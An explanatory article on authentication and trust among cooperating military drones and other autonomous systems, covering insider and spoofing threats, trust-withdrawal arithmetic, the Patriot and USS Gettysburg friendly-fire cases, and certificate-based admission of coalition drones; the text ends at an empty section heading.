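# Trust and authentication among cooperating autonomous military systems, and what to do when trust fails

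## What it means for one military machine to trust another

Armed forces increasingly operate drones, uncrewed boats, ground vehicles and network-defence software in groups that share information and divide the work. A member is one machine or software agent in such a group. The command system is the people and software that assign tasks to members and can change or withdraw their authority. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Leu and Merrick, 2016) treats trust mainly as a matter between people and machines, as most of the field does. Between two machines, trust means that one uses the other's report, or obeys its instruction, without checking it first.

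Suppose five delivery drones are flying in formation. Each one repeatedly reads its own position, radios it to the others, calculates its distance from them, and corrects its course to reach the destination, avoid collisions and stay with the group. Now one drone broadcasts a position that is several metres wrong. It holds valid keys, the signature on the message is genuine, and nobody has altered the message in transit. A neighbour that accepts the report calculates that the gap between them is widening, turns to close it, and hits an obstacle it would otherwise have passed safely.

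In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) produced crashes of this kind in simulation by feeding one drone false GPS signals. The misled drone did not crash, so it is hard to identify afterwards. Checks designed for single drones often miss errors of this size because ordinary GPS readings can be off by as much. The neighbour could reject the position report, but if the report was true, the neighbour would be left steering by an old position, which can also lead to a collision.

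### Three questions about a member

Whether to accept the report depends on who the member is, what software it runs, and whether it behaves as it should. A member can prove its identity with a credential, meaning a secret key or a signed certificate. Checking that proof is called authentication, and it is mutual when each side checks the other. Some devices can also issue an attestation, a signed report of what software they are running. No certificate covers behaviour, so somebody has to watch it, and it can change from one minute to the next.

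| Member | Valid credentials? | Approved software? | Behaves as it should? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger imitating a friendly drone | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Captured drone with altered software | Yes | No | Perhaps, for a while |
| Sound drone misled by forged satellite signals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drone whose supplier hid a harmful function in the approved software | Yes | Yes | Until the function runs |

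Computer scientists call a member Byzantine when it departs from its specification in any way, through fault or malice. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals, some of whom are traitors. An insider is a Byzantine member with valid credentials that an enemy has captured or hijacked, or that somebody built to deceive. A drone misled by forged signals is Byzantine, since it reports a wrong position, but it is not an insider, because nobody else controls it. Its partners cannot tell from the message alone whether it has been misled or is an insider. A false alarm occurs when the group judges a sound member faulty or hostile.

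Signatures keep strangers out, but they don't protect against a member that sends false data under its own valid name, as *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out. A drone can also pass its identity check on joining and be captured later in the same mission, so *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls for checks to continue after admission.

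### Why a captured member is worse than a tapped radio

In *Securing Autonomous Systems*, a 2006 study funded by the UK Ministry of Defence, Hayat, Reeve and colleagues at the University of Southampton and BAE Systems set out the basic argument. They observed that computer security had traditionally protected the message in transit and assumed that the sender was faithful and accurate. They thought this assumption would fail for military machines, because some would contain commercial parts from developers of unknown pedigree, some would belong to coalition partners who were only partly trusted, and some would learn and so behave in ways nobody had designed.

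An enemy who gets into a radio link can jam it, listen to it or send forged messages over it, though encryption and signatures make listening and forging harder. An enemy who gets into a member machine gains all its links and keys, and can then send false messages with genuine signatures and read the confidential reports its partners send. Hayat and colleagues therefore judged a compromised entity potentially more damaging than any compromised link. They allowed for some overlap, because seizing a link that carries remote-control commands can mean seizing part or all of the machine. Their paper describes work in progress and reports no experiment, so its conclusions rest on reasoning alone.

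One account, which draws on earlier work by Bradshaw and colleagues, divides trust into competence, benevolence and compliance. Competence is the ability to do a task reliably and in a way that serves the overall goal. Benevolence is confidence that one is safe from malicious intent, which for a drone depends on whose purposes its software serves. Compliance is conformity with supervisory controls, which should make up for gaps in competence and limit the damage from malice. A commander should not rely on a scout drone with an excellent camera but enemy software, because it lacks benevolence, or on one with friendly software but a cracked lens, because it lacks competence.

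Competence can be tested, but Hayat and colleagues thought benevolence hardly can, because the motives behind an entity's actions at a given moment are difficult to establish. They also knew of no clear scientific or procedural way to prevent malicious behaviour. They therefore recommended a "train and test" strategy for competence alone, and accepted that a member that passes might still turn out to be hostile. They wanted information to carry a record of its origin, so that others could trace a false report to its source. To address the remaining risk, they recommended least privilege, the rule that each member gets only the information and authority its current role needs.

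*Information Security Implications of Autonomous Systems*, a companion paper by Hayat, Reeve and colleagues, gives a worked example. An aircraft returning from a reconnaissance flight meets a second aircraft, which requests enemy positions and friendly plans. The first requires a certificate signed by a commander whom both sides recognise. The certificate establishes the second aircraft's identity and role, and the role determines how much information it may receive. For example, it might receive supply drop points for the next three hours, even if the first aircraft holds them for the next two days. Both aircraft also estimate the risk of the exchange, which depends partly on the enemy's ability to eavesdrop, and the exchange does not take place if the risk exceeds a set limit. If an enemy controlled the second aircraft, he would obtain only the information its role allowed.

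Least privilege works better against leaks than against false reports. In the formation of five drones, the harm came from a member telling its neighbours where it was, and a formation can hardly fly if it stops a member from reporting its position. Least privilege also depends on somebody keeping the privileges up to date. Hayat and colleagues point out that machines whose roles change often need frequent contact with the servers that record their rights, while greater self-sufficiency is meant to reduce that contact. A cancelled right may keep working until news of the cancellation arrives.

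### Keeping a bad member, losing a good one

Any rule for withdrawing trust will sometimes keep a bad member and sometimes throw out a good one. Mahesh and colleagues measured something close to both errors in a civilian simulation. Teams of drones, usually eight, explored offices, tunnels, warehouses and forests and shared their maps. One compromised drone invented fake teammates, which claimed areas and sent fabricated scans. With eight crude fakes and no defence, the team left on average 25% of a map unexplored, and 45% in offices, compared with 0.2% without an attacker. The mission ended early, with maps that looked complete. Soldiers relying on such a map would walk into rooms that no drone had seen. The compromised drone sent honest data under its own name, so the figures measure the harm from false identities. The study did not test an insider that sends false data under its own name.

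The opposite error was rare. Across 2,350 missions, a drone wrongly stopped trusting an honest teammate only twice, both times in a team of sixteen, and the other honest teammates went on trusting the rejected drone. This count makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it is, because it includes undefended missions, in which no drone could reject another, and because every simulated drone knew its own position exactly.

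The harm done by trusting a compromised machine or excluding a sound one depends on the machine's job. A compromised member that supplies target positions can send a weapon at friendly troops, and one that only listens can reveal where the rest of the group is. Excluding a sound member deprives the group of a camera, a weapon or a radio relay, and in a group of one scout and two bombers, losing the scout probably ends the mission. The enemy can also cause false alarms deliberately. If forged satellite signals make a sound drone look compromised, its own side removes it and the enemy doesn't have to shoot it down.

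A little arithmetic shows how the two costs set the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a suspect member is bad, *K* the cost of keeping a bad member and *L* the cost of losing a good one. Keeping the suspect costs *pK* on average and removing it costs (1 − *p*)*L*, so removal is the better choice when

*p* > *L* / (*K* + *L*).

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 members, 10 are insiders, and a check catches 95% of insiders while wrongly flagging 2% of sound members. It flags about 10 insiders and 20 sound members, so a flagged member has roughly a one-in-three chance of being an insider. If keeping an insider does nine times as much harm as losing a sound member, the probability threshold for removal is 10%, and the command system should remove every flagged member, even though about two in three are sound. If the harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the system should remove none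 of them on this evidence alone.

### What a group can do with a suspect

Removal is seldom the only choice. Roughly the same arithmetic applies to milder steps, with *L* now standing for the harm that the step does to a sound member, and where that harm is small a slight suspicion is enough. In order of severity, the steps are:

1. Give its reports less weight. Partners keep using the member's data but let other sources outvote it. If the suspicion is wrong, the group loses a little accuracy.

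2. Ask for more evidence. A partner can look for itself or consult another witness, and the command system can set a test task. The swarm manager that Wang and colleagues propose admits drones it rates as highly credible, rejects those it rates low and refers the doubtful ones to their neighbours for a joint assessment.

3. Quarantine it. The member stays in the group, but its partners ignore its messages or limit its part in the work. In the strictest version of this that Mahesh and colleagues tried before adding further identity rules, a drone stored data from an unconfirmed teammate and used it only after seeing a body where the teammate claimed to be, or after two witnesses had vouched for one. With no attacker present, the rule lengthened the time to explore 90% of a map from 134 to 155 seconds. Under the subtler attacks it took 164 seconds, against 213 for a defence that sent drones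 to verify doubtful reports, so ignoring suspects was cheaper than investigating them. Two compromised drones together still got false data through, most likely by vouching for each other's fakes.

4. Restrict its tasks. The command system takes away particular powers, such as choosing targets or relaying orders, and leaves work in which a false report does little harm. This is least privilege applied after the fact.

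5. Recall or repair it. The member returns for inspection, clean software and new keys. The step suits a faulty member better than a hijacked one, which may not obey, or may bring the enemy's sensors to the base.

6. Disable it. The command system can cancel the member's credentials so that others stop accepting it, which is revocation, or it can shut down or destroy the machine. A machine in enemy hands should also lose its secrets. Hayat and colleagues noted that wiping a whole memory to military standards can take more time and power than an emergency leaves, and suggested keeping the memory encrypted and erasing only the much smaller keys. They added that even this might fail when the moment came.

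A partner can decide from its own evidence to discount, question or ignore another member. Restricting, recalling or disabling that member requires authority over it, which has to come through a working link or from instructions loaded before departure.

### What military swarms can do in 2026

The groups of uncrewed aircraft that armed forces fly in 2026 are mostly small, and people still make many of the decisions. Dstl, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reported in September that the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a test bed of eight uncrewed aircraft under collective control. The intended uses include reconnaissance, and the Army plans further trials for 2026 and 2027. The first development phase finished in April, according to the Armed Forces Minister, Al Carns, whom Forces News quoted. In its statement, Dstl did not mention any trial in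 which one of the aircraft was captured or deceived.

Ukraine has gone further in actual use. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist in March 2026, describes a system called Pasika, whose drones fly themselves to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator assigns targets. The article says the Ukrainian firm Swarmer reportedly succeeded in September 2025 with one scout and two bombers under a single operator, and has tested groups of up to 25. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the radio networks are hard to scale up. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* announced in November 2026 that one battalion had doubled its cargo deliveries within a month by flying drones in groups. The ministry gave no absolute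 figures. The drones navigate without GPS, and the operator takes manual control only for the final minutes.

RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* argues that concentrating on full autonomy misses nearer-term gains from a salvo controlled by one operator, with some automatic response to threats.

Even simple groups already depend on members reading one another correctly. The Straits Times reports that Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours to mark their order of attack, and that a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move out of turn and lead its followers to do the same. This can happen without enemy interference. The American firm Auterion sells software that lets a drone automatically take over a lost partner's target, so a false report of a loss could redirect a weapon. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes a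 2026 experiment in which British, American and Australian swarms exchanged data directly. A drone may therefore now have to act on reports from a machine that another country built, programmed and issued with cryptographic keys.

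## Friend-or-foe identification and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armed forces have had to recognise allied machines for decades, especially aircraft. Their main tool is identification friend or foe (IFF), a form of authentication by radio. Patriot batteries fire guided missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. IFF did not prevent American Patriot batteries from shooting down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Both jets had crews on board and people supervised the batteries, so the shootdowns are only an analogy for what could happen in autonomous groups. Still, this evidence comes from real losses examined by official inquiries, unlike most evidence on trust between machines.

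### Challenge, reply and silence

An IFF exchange needs an interrogator, usually beside the weapon or its radar, and a transponder in the aircraft. The encrypted version in use in 2003, Mode 4, worked roughly like this:

1. Before the mission, crews load the same secret key into the interrogators and the transponders.
2. The interrogator sends a coded challenge towards an unidentified track, meaning a moving object that the radar is following.
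3. The transponder uses the key to check that the challenge is genuine. If the check fails it sends nothing, because a reply would reveal the aircraft to any enemy who transmitted a challenge.
4. If the check succeeds, the transponder sends a coded reply that depends on the challenge.
5. The interrogator checks the reply, and the operator's display marks the track as friendly.

A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy without the key can hardly produce one. However, a captured aircraft with a working transponder would also reply correctly. Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, is much weaker evidence because anyone who learns the code can send it.

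IFF can confirm a friend but cannot identify a foe, because a missing reply does not show that a target is hostile. A hostile missile does not reply, but neither does a friendly aircraft whose transponder has lost power or holds an out-of-date key, or an airliner that never carried the military equipment. The problem may also be on the weapon's side. The interrogator may lack the right codes, jamming may block the reply, or the display may fail to show a reply that did arrive.

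### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings on how a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado early on 23 March 2003, local time. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to their base in Kuwait. As the pilot began his descent, the Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their radar display. Such missiles home in on radar emissions, and this one appeared to be coming straight at them. The crew challenged the track by IFF and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

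The Board listed eight contributory factors.

| Factor | What the Board found |
|---|---|
| Missile classification | The criteria in the Patriot computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and should have fitted the known Iraqi threat |
| Rules of engagement | They were too weak to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a misclassified friend |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on false alarms |
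| Isolated operation | The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture |
| The battery's IFF procedures | The Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about |
| Routing and airspace control | A return procedure that allowed for the Patriots' arcs of fire might have sent the aircraft another way |
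| Orders and instructions | The guidance to aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading |

The computer classified the Tornado as a missile based on its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The crew therefore could not treat the missing reply as independent confirmation of the classification. Repeating the challenge would have added almost no information, because a transponder without power never replies. Waiting would have helped more. The Board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

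Nobody on the British side had noticed the fault. Ground crew tested the encrypted Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported nothing wrong, and the navigator checked his switches at the proper times. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during the mission. It considered a power supply failure the most likely explanation, and learned that some such failures produced no warning in the cockpit. Crews had procedures for flying with failed IFF, but could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

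The effect of the missing Mode 1 codes is harder to assess. The Ministry of Defence plausibly suggests that the battery might have had difficulty obtaining them because it lacked its own voice and data links to headquarters. The Board held that their absence made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado could not have answered in Mode 1 either, so the codes would not have helped.

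American and British officials stressed different causes. US Central Command, which ran American operations in the region, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the American Forces Press Service, reported its investigators' finding that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence. The British minister's statement in Hansard (2004), the record of the UK Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The findings are compatible, but the British one is more useful to designers of such systems. If the crew could obey every rule and still kill two allies, then a working transponder was the only protection friendly aircraft had under those rules.

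Finding the cause took far longer than the minute the crew had to act. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*, in its table of delayed inquiries, attributed twelve months to the wait for a study of the aircraft's IFF and to trouble obtaining American technical data in a compatible format.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003 Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 fighter near Karbala as he flew back to his carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the summary that Central Command released twenty months later. The crew of one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the air defence command centre, which designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later the crew of a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at them. The matching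 reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had been nearly cut off from other units, whereas these crews had working links that spread the error. Agreement between observers is strong evidence only when they would not make the same mistake for the same reason. If two observers each misclassify one aircraft in a hundred, independently of each other, both will be wrong about the same aircraft one time in ten thousand. If they use the same type of radar and the same classification software, the figure may be closer to one in a hundred, and the second report adds little. Whether that happened here is uncertain, because Central Command did not explain why the operators took the jet for a missile. It also did not attribute the loss to IFF, so the case is better evidence about corroboration between observers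 than about an aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query.

### The Defense Science Board's review

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's record in the war. Its full report is classified, but according to the public summary, Mode 4 had performed "very poorly". Many training exercises had already exposed the weakness, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. Data did not pass reliably between Patriot, radar aircraft and warships, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

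The same panel called the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. They clearly succeeded against eight and probably against the ninth, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. Acting quickly and trusting the system was useful, because a crew that hesitated over every track might have let a missile through.

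The difficulty was the large number of friendly flights. The war included nine such engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights, which the panel rounded to one enemy for every 4,000 friends. Because some 60 Patriot units were in the field, the panel estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. If every unit had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million sightings, and a one-in-a-million error would have occurred two or three times.

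The ratio also determines how much silence is worth. Suppose there are *N* friendly aircraft for each missile, a fraction *s* of them fail to reply, and a fraction *f* of those silent aircraft happen to fly like a missile. Suppose too that a real missile never replies and always fits the profile. The probability that a silent, missile-like track is a missile is then

*p* = 1 / (1 + *Nsf*).

With *N* at 4,000, some hypothetical failure rates give these results:

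| | 1 in 100 silent friends fits the missile profile | 1 in 10 fits it |
|---|---|---|
| **1% of friends fail to reply** | 71% | 20% |
| **10% of friends fail to reply** | 20% | 2.4% |

The public summary gives no failure rate for Mode 4, so it doesn't show which cell describes Iraq. But bad IFF and broad classification criteria both lower the probability that a target is a missile, and the two inquiries found both problems. By the threshold rule for removing a suspect member, firing at a probability of 20% makes sense only if a missile strike would do more than four times the harm of killing a friendly crew. At 2.4%, it would have to do more than forty times the harm. The ratio for anti-radiation missiles was presumably even worse, since all nine missiles in the count were ballistic.

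The panel wanted the Mode 4 faults found and fixed, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better sharing of the air picture, and more control by operators. More control is the least certain of these remedies, because it depends on operators having the information and practice to disagree with the machine. The operators who shot down the Tornado did make the decision to fire, but they had a misleading symbol, no wider air picture and a minute to decide. Some of the officers' skills in tracking aircraft had also deteriorated after twelve years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

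### Mode 5 and the loss over the Red Sea

Mode 5 was still in development when the panel was briefed on it in February 2004, but it has since largely replaced Mode 4 in NATO forces. It uses stronger encryption and spreads its signal to make it harder for an enemy to detect or jam. Its codes depend on the time of day, so a recorded reply soon stops working. A transponder can add the aircraft's position and an individual identifier to its reply. Just before firing, an operator can also send a special challenge that a transponder answers even if the pilot has left it on standby.

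These changes make a correct reply more trustworthy and unnecessary silence rarer. They do not help a transponder that has no power, and because replies now depend on time, a friend whose clock is badly wrong cannot give a valid one. The challenge before firing is also useless if the shooter's equipment does not show the reply.

Faults in the shooter's own IFF system contributed to the loss of an American jet in December 2024. The American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman, mistaking them for anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group then attacking the ships. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and the other passed a plane's length or two behind its target. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account of the Navy's investigation, the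 ship had suffered intermittent IFF faults. The display sometimes showed stale IFF data and sometimes no Mode 5 data at all, and the sailors on watch did not know that the system was failing.

Other sources of information were also weak that night. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown" in the ship's system. That label protects an aircraft only if there is a rule for what the crew must do before firing at an unknown track.

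The investigators found that, despite the faulty equipment, the captain had enough information overall to know better. They also criticised the ship's procedures and its lack of practice with the carrier group, with which it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* also notes that the Navy did not blame a single hardware fault. The crew assumed that no friendly aircraft were present because their display showed none. The same kind of error had occurred in Kuwait more than twenty years earlier, but this time the fault was in the shooter's equipment. The case does not show that Mode 5 itself is defective.

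### A silent member of an autonomous group

An autonomous group could repeat these errors faster. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military autonomy, explains that a semi-autonomous weapon stops for human approval, while a supervised one carries on unless somebody intervenes. The damage from a supervised weapon therefore depends partly on how long a person needs to notice the failure, understand it and act. Over the Red Sea, somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", but for almost five minutes the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire, according to Marine Corps Times. A drone has no pilot to make that call, and if a single power failure has disabled both its transponder and its radio, it cannot send any warning.

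Scharre also warns that weapons of one type may share a fault and fail together. The Navy found a similar problem after the Gettysburg incident, when it learned that the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet. An officer told TWZ that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting that and other defects in the ships' combat system.

False alarms do more harm when one fault affects many drones at once. Losing a cheap drone does far less harm than killing two airmen, so a commander could reasonably let a group fire on a silent drone at a lower probability that it is hostile than he would accept for a crewed jet. But a bad software update or a jammer could silence thirty friendly drones at once, and the group would then destroy them all, even though each decision to fire seemed acceptable on its own. If the number of silent members rises suddenly, the command system should check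 its own equipment and the radio environment before treating those members as suspect.

The RAF's remedies after the Tornado shootdown transfer fairly well to drones because they do not depend on a pilot's judgement. The commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to answer an IFF challenge from a control authority after take-off, and wanted cockpit warnings to cover every way the IFF could fail. A group of drones could run the same check after launch and again on the way home, with the result sent to each drone over a separate channel. If the result showed that a drone's replies were not getting through, the drone could stay out of its partners' arcs of fire or return by an agreed corridor.

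## Admitting drones from several countries to one swarm

When a coalition swarm loses drones in combat, some of the replacements will come from another country. Akram, Markantonakis and colleagues distinguished static fleets, whose drones stay together for the whole mission, from dynamic fleets, which drones can enter and leave (*Security, Privacy and Safety Evaluation of Dynamic and Static Fleets of Drones*, 2017). A coalition swarm is dynamic, and its drones also have different owners. A new drone may share no secret key with the others and may never have exchanged a message with them.

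Lassfolk and Kari, in *Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms*, a 2025 conference paper from Finland, proposed that every message carry proof of who sent it. This resembles IFF for aircraft, except that nobody has to transmit a challenge first. They offer a design and pseudocode but no tests. The design builds on their wider concept for bringing drones into a coalition swarm, which Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, describe as a two-layer, certificate-based trust model. The identification paper does not use that term, but trust in it has two steps, in which a drone trusts certain authorities and, through them, the drones whose certificates they have signed.

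### From the depot to a foreign swarm

Lassfolk and Kari's scenario is a war in four phases. A country prepares its defences, uses its own equipment to fight an invader, receives support from allies, and returns the equipment to depots once it has driven the invader back. Identification is hardest in the third phase, because no single organisation controls all the machines on the battlefield. Some are cheap civilian drones that carry messages or draw attention away from valuable military ones.

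Each drone has a private key, which it keeps secret and uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, with which anyone can check its signatures. A certificate ties the public key to a particular drone. It has five fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | A short name for the authority that signed the certificate |
| Subject | The drone's public key, which serves as its identity |
| Validity | The dates between which the certificate counts |
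| Properties | What the drone can do, such as relaying messages |
| Issuer's signature | Proof that the authority approved the other four fields |

The issuer is a "trusted third party", which in a coalition would normally be a national authority. Suppose that an Estonian swarm has lost its radio relay and a cheap Finnish drone flies in to replace it. An expensive Estonian reconnaissance drone needs the relay but wants to hide its own position for as long as possible. Under Lassfolk and Kari's design, the Finnish drone would join as follows:

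1. In a Finnish depot, perhaps years earlier, technicians give the drone its keys and a certificate from the Finnish authority. They also load the public keys of every authority it should trust, including the Estonian one. The Estonian drone gets the same preparation at home.

2. The Finnish drone arrives and talks to other drones or announces its relay service. To each message it adds its certificate, the time, a sequence number that rises by one each time, and a signature over the whole message.

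3. The Estonian drone listens without transmitting. It checks that it trusts the issuer, that the time stamp is recent, that the certificate is valid, and that the signature matches the message. The first two checks need no cryptography, so it can discard much unwanted traffic cheaply.

4. If the message passes, the Estonian drone adds the newcomer to its list of trusted neighbours, and reads in the certificate that it can relay messages.

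5. The Estonian drone sends its first message, with its own certificate attached. The Finnish drone makes the same checks and then relays the message at high power, so the enemy sees a strong signal from the cheap drone and only a weak one from the valuable drone.

Nobody has to contact headquarters during this exchange, because the two countries settled the matter beforehand. This is the scheme's main strength, but the depot has to know in advance who the allies will be. If a country joins the coalition late, its authority's key must reach drones already in the field. Lassfolk and Kari allow for such updates. An enemy who forged one could admit any number of drones, so the list of authorities needs better protection than any single certificate.

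The process for leaving a swarm is less well defined. A drone that flies home stops transmitting, but its certificate remains valid until it expires. A civilian drone that goes back to its owner may still hold military credentials unless somebody deletes them. Ödling, Listou and colleagues are developing delivery drones for both rural and front-line use. In *Civilian-military asset handover* (2026), they call the secure transfer of a drone to a military operator and back an unsolved challenge.

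### Mutual authentication and replayed messages

In the Finnish drone's case, authentication becomes mutual only at the fifth step. Most protocols get there by an exchange of challenges:

1. The newcomer sends its certificate and a random number that it has never used before.

2. The member answers with its own certificate, a second random number, and a signature over both numbers and both identities.

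3. The newcomer checks that signature, then signs the same numbers and identities in a different form and sends the result back.

Each side has now verified that the other holds the right private key. An enemy cannot reuse a recording of an earlier exchange, because each exchange uses different numbers. However, the first drone to transmit reveals itself before it has verified who is listening, so Lassfolk and Kari rejected this approach for valuable drones and used time stamps instead.

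*Toward Blockchain-Assisted Zero-Trust Secure Communication for Decentralized UAV Swarms in GPS-Denied Environments* (2026), a preprint that has not been through peer review, gives the usual rules against replay in exact form. If a drone sends a message at time *t*ₘ and its partner receives it at *t*ᵣ, the partner accepts it only when

*t*ᵣ − *t*ₘ ≤ message lifetime + allowed clock error,

and only when its sequence number is higher than the last one accepted from that sender. With a lifetime of two seconds and a clock allowance of one second, a recording is useless after about three seconds. The sequence number stops an enemy from repeating a message even within those three seconds.

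The sequence number does not help at a first meeting, because the listener has no earlier number to compare it with, so Lassfolk and Kari leave that check out of their pseudocode. An enemy could therefore record the Finnish drone's announcement and repeat it at once from a transmitter near the Estonian drone. The message would pass every check, and if the Estonian drone replied, it would give away its position. Random challenges would not entirely prevent this, since a fast enough relay could pass the challenges and responses between the two drones. If the Finnish drone included its position in the signed message, the Estonian drone could check whether the signal came from roughly the right direction.

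Time stamps also require the drones' clocks to agree. Jamming satellite navigation has little effect on the clocks during a single mission, since a quartz clock with an error of ten parts per million drifts by less than a second a day. Forged satellite signals are worse, because if they set a drone's clock back by an hour, it will reject current messages from the other drones and may accept recordings an hour old.

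### Keys from the chip and reports on the software

An enemy who opens a captured drone may be able to copy a private key from its memory. A physically unclonable function makes this harder by deriving the key from tiny, random differences between chips of the same design. In one common type, thousands of memory cells settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, in a pattern unique to that chip. The drone reads the pattern, corrects for the few cells that change with heat or age, and calculates the key from the result. The key exists only while the drone needs it, and the same software on another chip produces a different key.

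*Secure and Decentralised Swarm Authentication Using Hardware Security Primitives* (Ahmad and Asli, 2026) describes an admission scheme built on such chips. A master broadcasts a token, the drones answer after random delays, and the scheme uses statistics to detect answers from clones, recordings or impostors. The values derived from the chips change from round to round. In simulations, the method needed little computation, detected anomalies quickly and worked despite radio interference. Simulations are weak evidence about the chips themselves, whose behaviour depends on heat, vibration and age.

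Ahmad and Asli wanted to avoid central authorities and keys distributed in advance, because they thought certificate systems needed too much computing power and connectivity for small drones. Lassfolk and Kari's design partly answers the connectivity objection, since a drone already holds the issuers' keys when it takes off. A coalition can hardly avoid advance registration anyway. An Estonian drone cannot tell from a chip's random pattern that the chip belongs to Finland, so someone has to vouch for it. The simplest way to combine the two approaches is to derive the private key from the chip and have the national authority certify the matching public key.

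An enemy could still leave the chip in place and change the software around it, which attestation is meant to detect. When the drone starts, a small protected program calculates a digital fingerprint of each piece of software before it runs, and a security chip stores the results. A partner then sends a random number, the security chip signs that number together with the fingerprints, and the partner compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions. Changing a single bit of the software changes its fingerprint, and the random number prevents the drone from reusing a report from before the change. Akram and colleagues describe earlier designs of this kind, in which a secure chip in each drone lets partners check that the drone is in a trusted state before they open a channel to it.

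Finland may not want Estonia to inspect its drones' software, but Finland's authority could sign a list of fingerprints of the approved versions without revealing the code. The list would also have to stay current. If Finland fixes a security flaw while the Estonian swarm is out of contact, the swarm will reject the repaired drones and accept those that still have the flaw.

Attestation normally covers what the drone loaded at start-up, so an intruder who later takes control of a running program may leave the fingerprint unchanged. The measuring program must also be protected from the intruder, or it can report a clean fingerprint for altered software. Borghoff and colleagues propose going further by putting rules on timing and authorisation into a programmable chip, so that the drone's main software could not bypass them. They have not built a prototype, and they regard letting members join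 and leave without weakening the guarantees as an open problem.

### What the checks cost

Lassfolk and Kari estimate, from an earlier dissertation with working implementations, that the extra fields add 13–27% to a message carrying 500 to 1,000 bytes of data, which is consistent with a fixed addition of about 130 bytes. That is negligible for a picture, but a 50-byte position report would grow to about 180 bytes. The addition would probably be larger with the signature method they mention as an example, because its two signatures alone take up 128 bytes and the public key adds more. A drone can save computing time by storing certificates it has already checked, so that it has only one signature to verify per message.

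When two swarms of 20 drones meet, there are 400 pairs to authenticate if each drone must check every drone in the other swarm. *Group Authentication for Drone Swarms* (2021) avoids this by letting designated guard drones from the two swarms authenticate each other on behalf of the rest. This greatly reduces the number of checks, but a single captured guard could then admit a hostile swarm.

Ozmen, Farrukh and colleagues concluded in *Rethinking Secure Pairing in Drone Swarms* that no existing method of setting up secure links, including those using public keys, fully met the needs of a swarm. MAVLink, a widely used language for commanding drones, has supported signed messages since its second version. Yet almost no real fleet running PX4, a popular open-source autopilot, turns signing on, according to the abstract of a talk scheduled for 9 October 2026 at Open Source Summit Europe. The speaker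 blames a lack of tools for distributing, changing and cancelling keys across dozens of aircraft, and says that most swarms therefore accept any correctly formatted command. The talk also presents a remedy, so the speaker has an interest in the claim, but managing the keys is plausibly a bigger obstacle than calculating the signatures.

### Cancelling the credentials of a captured drone

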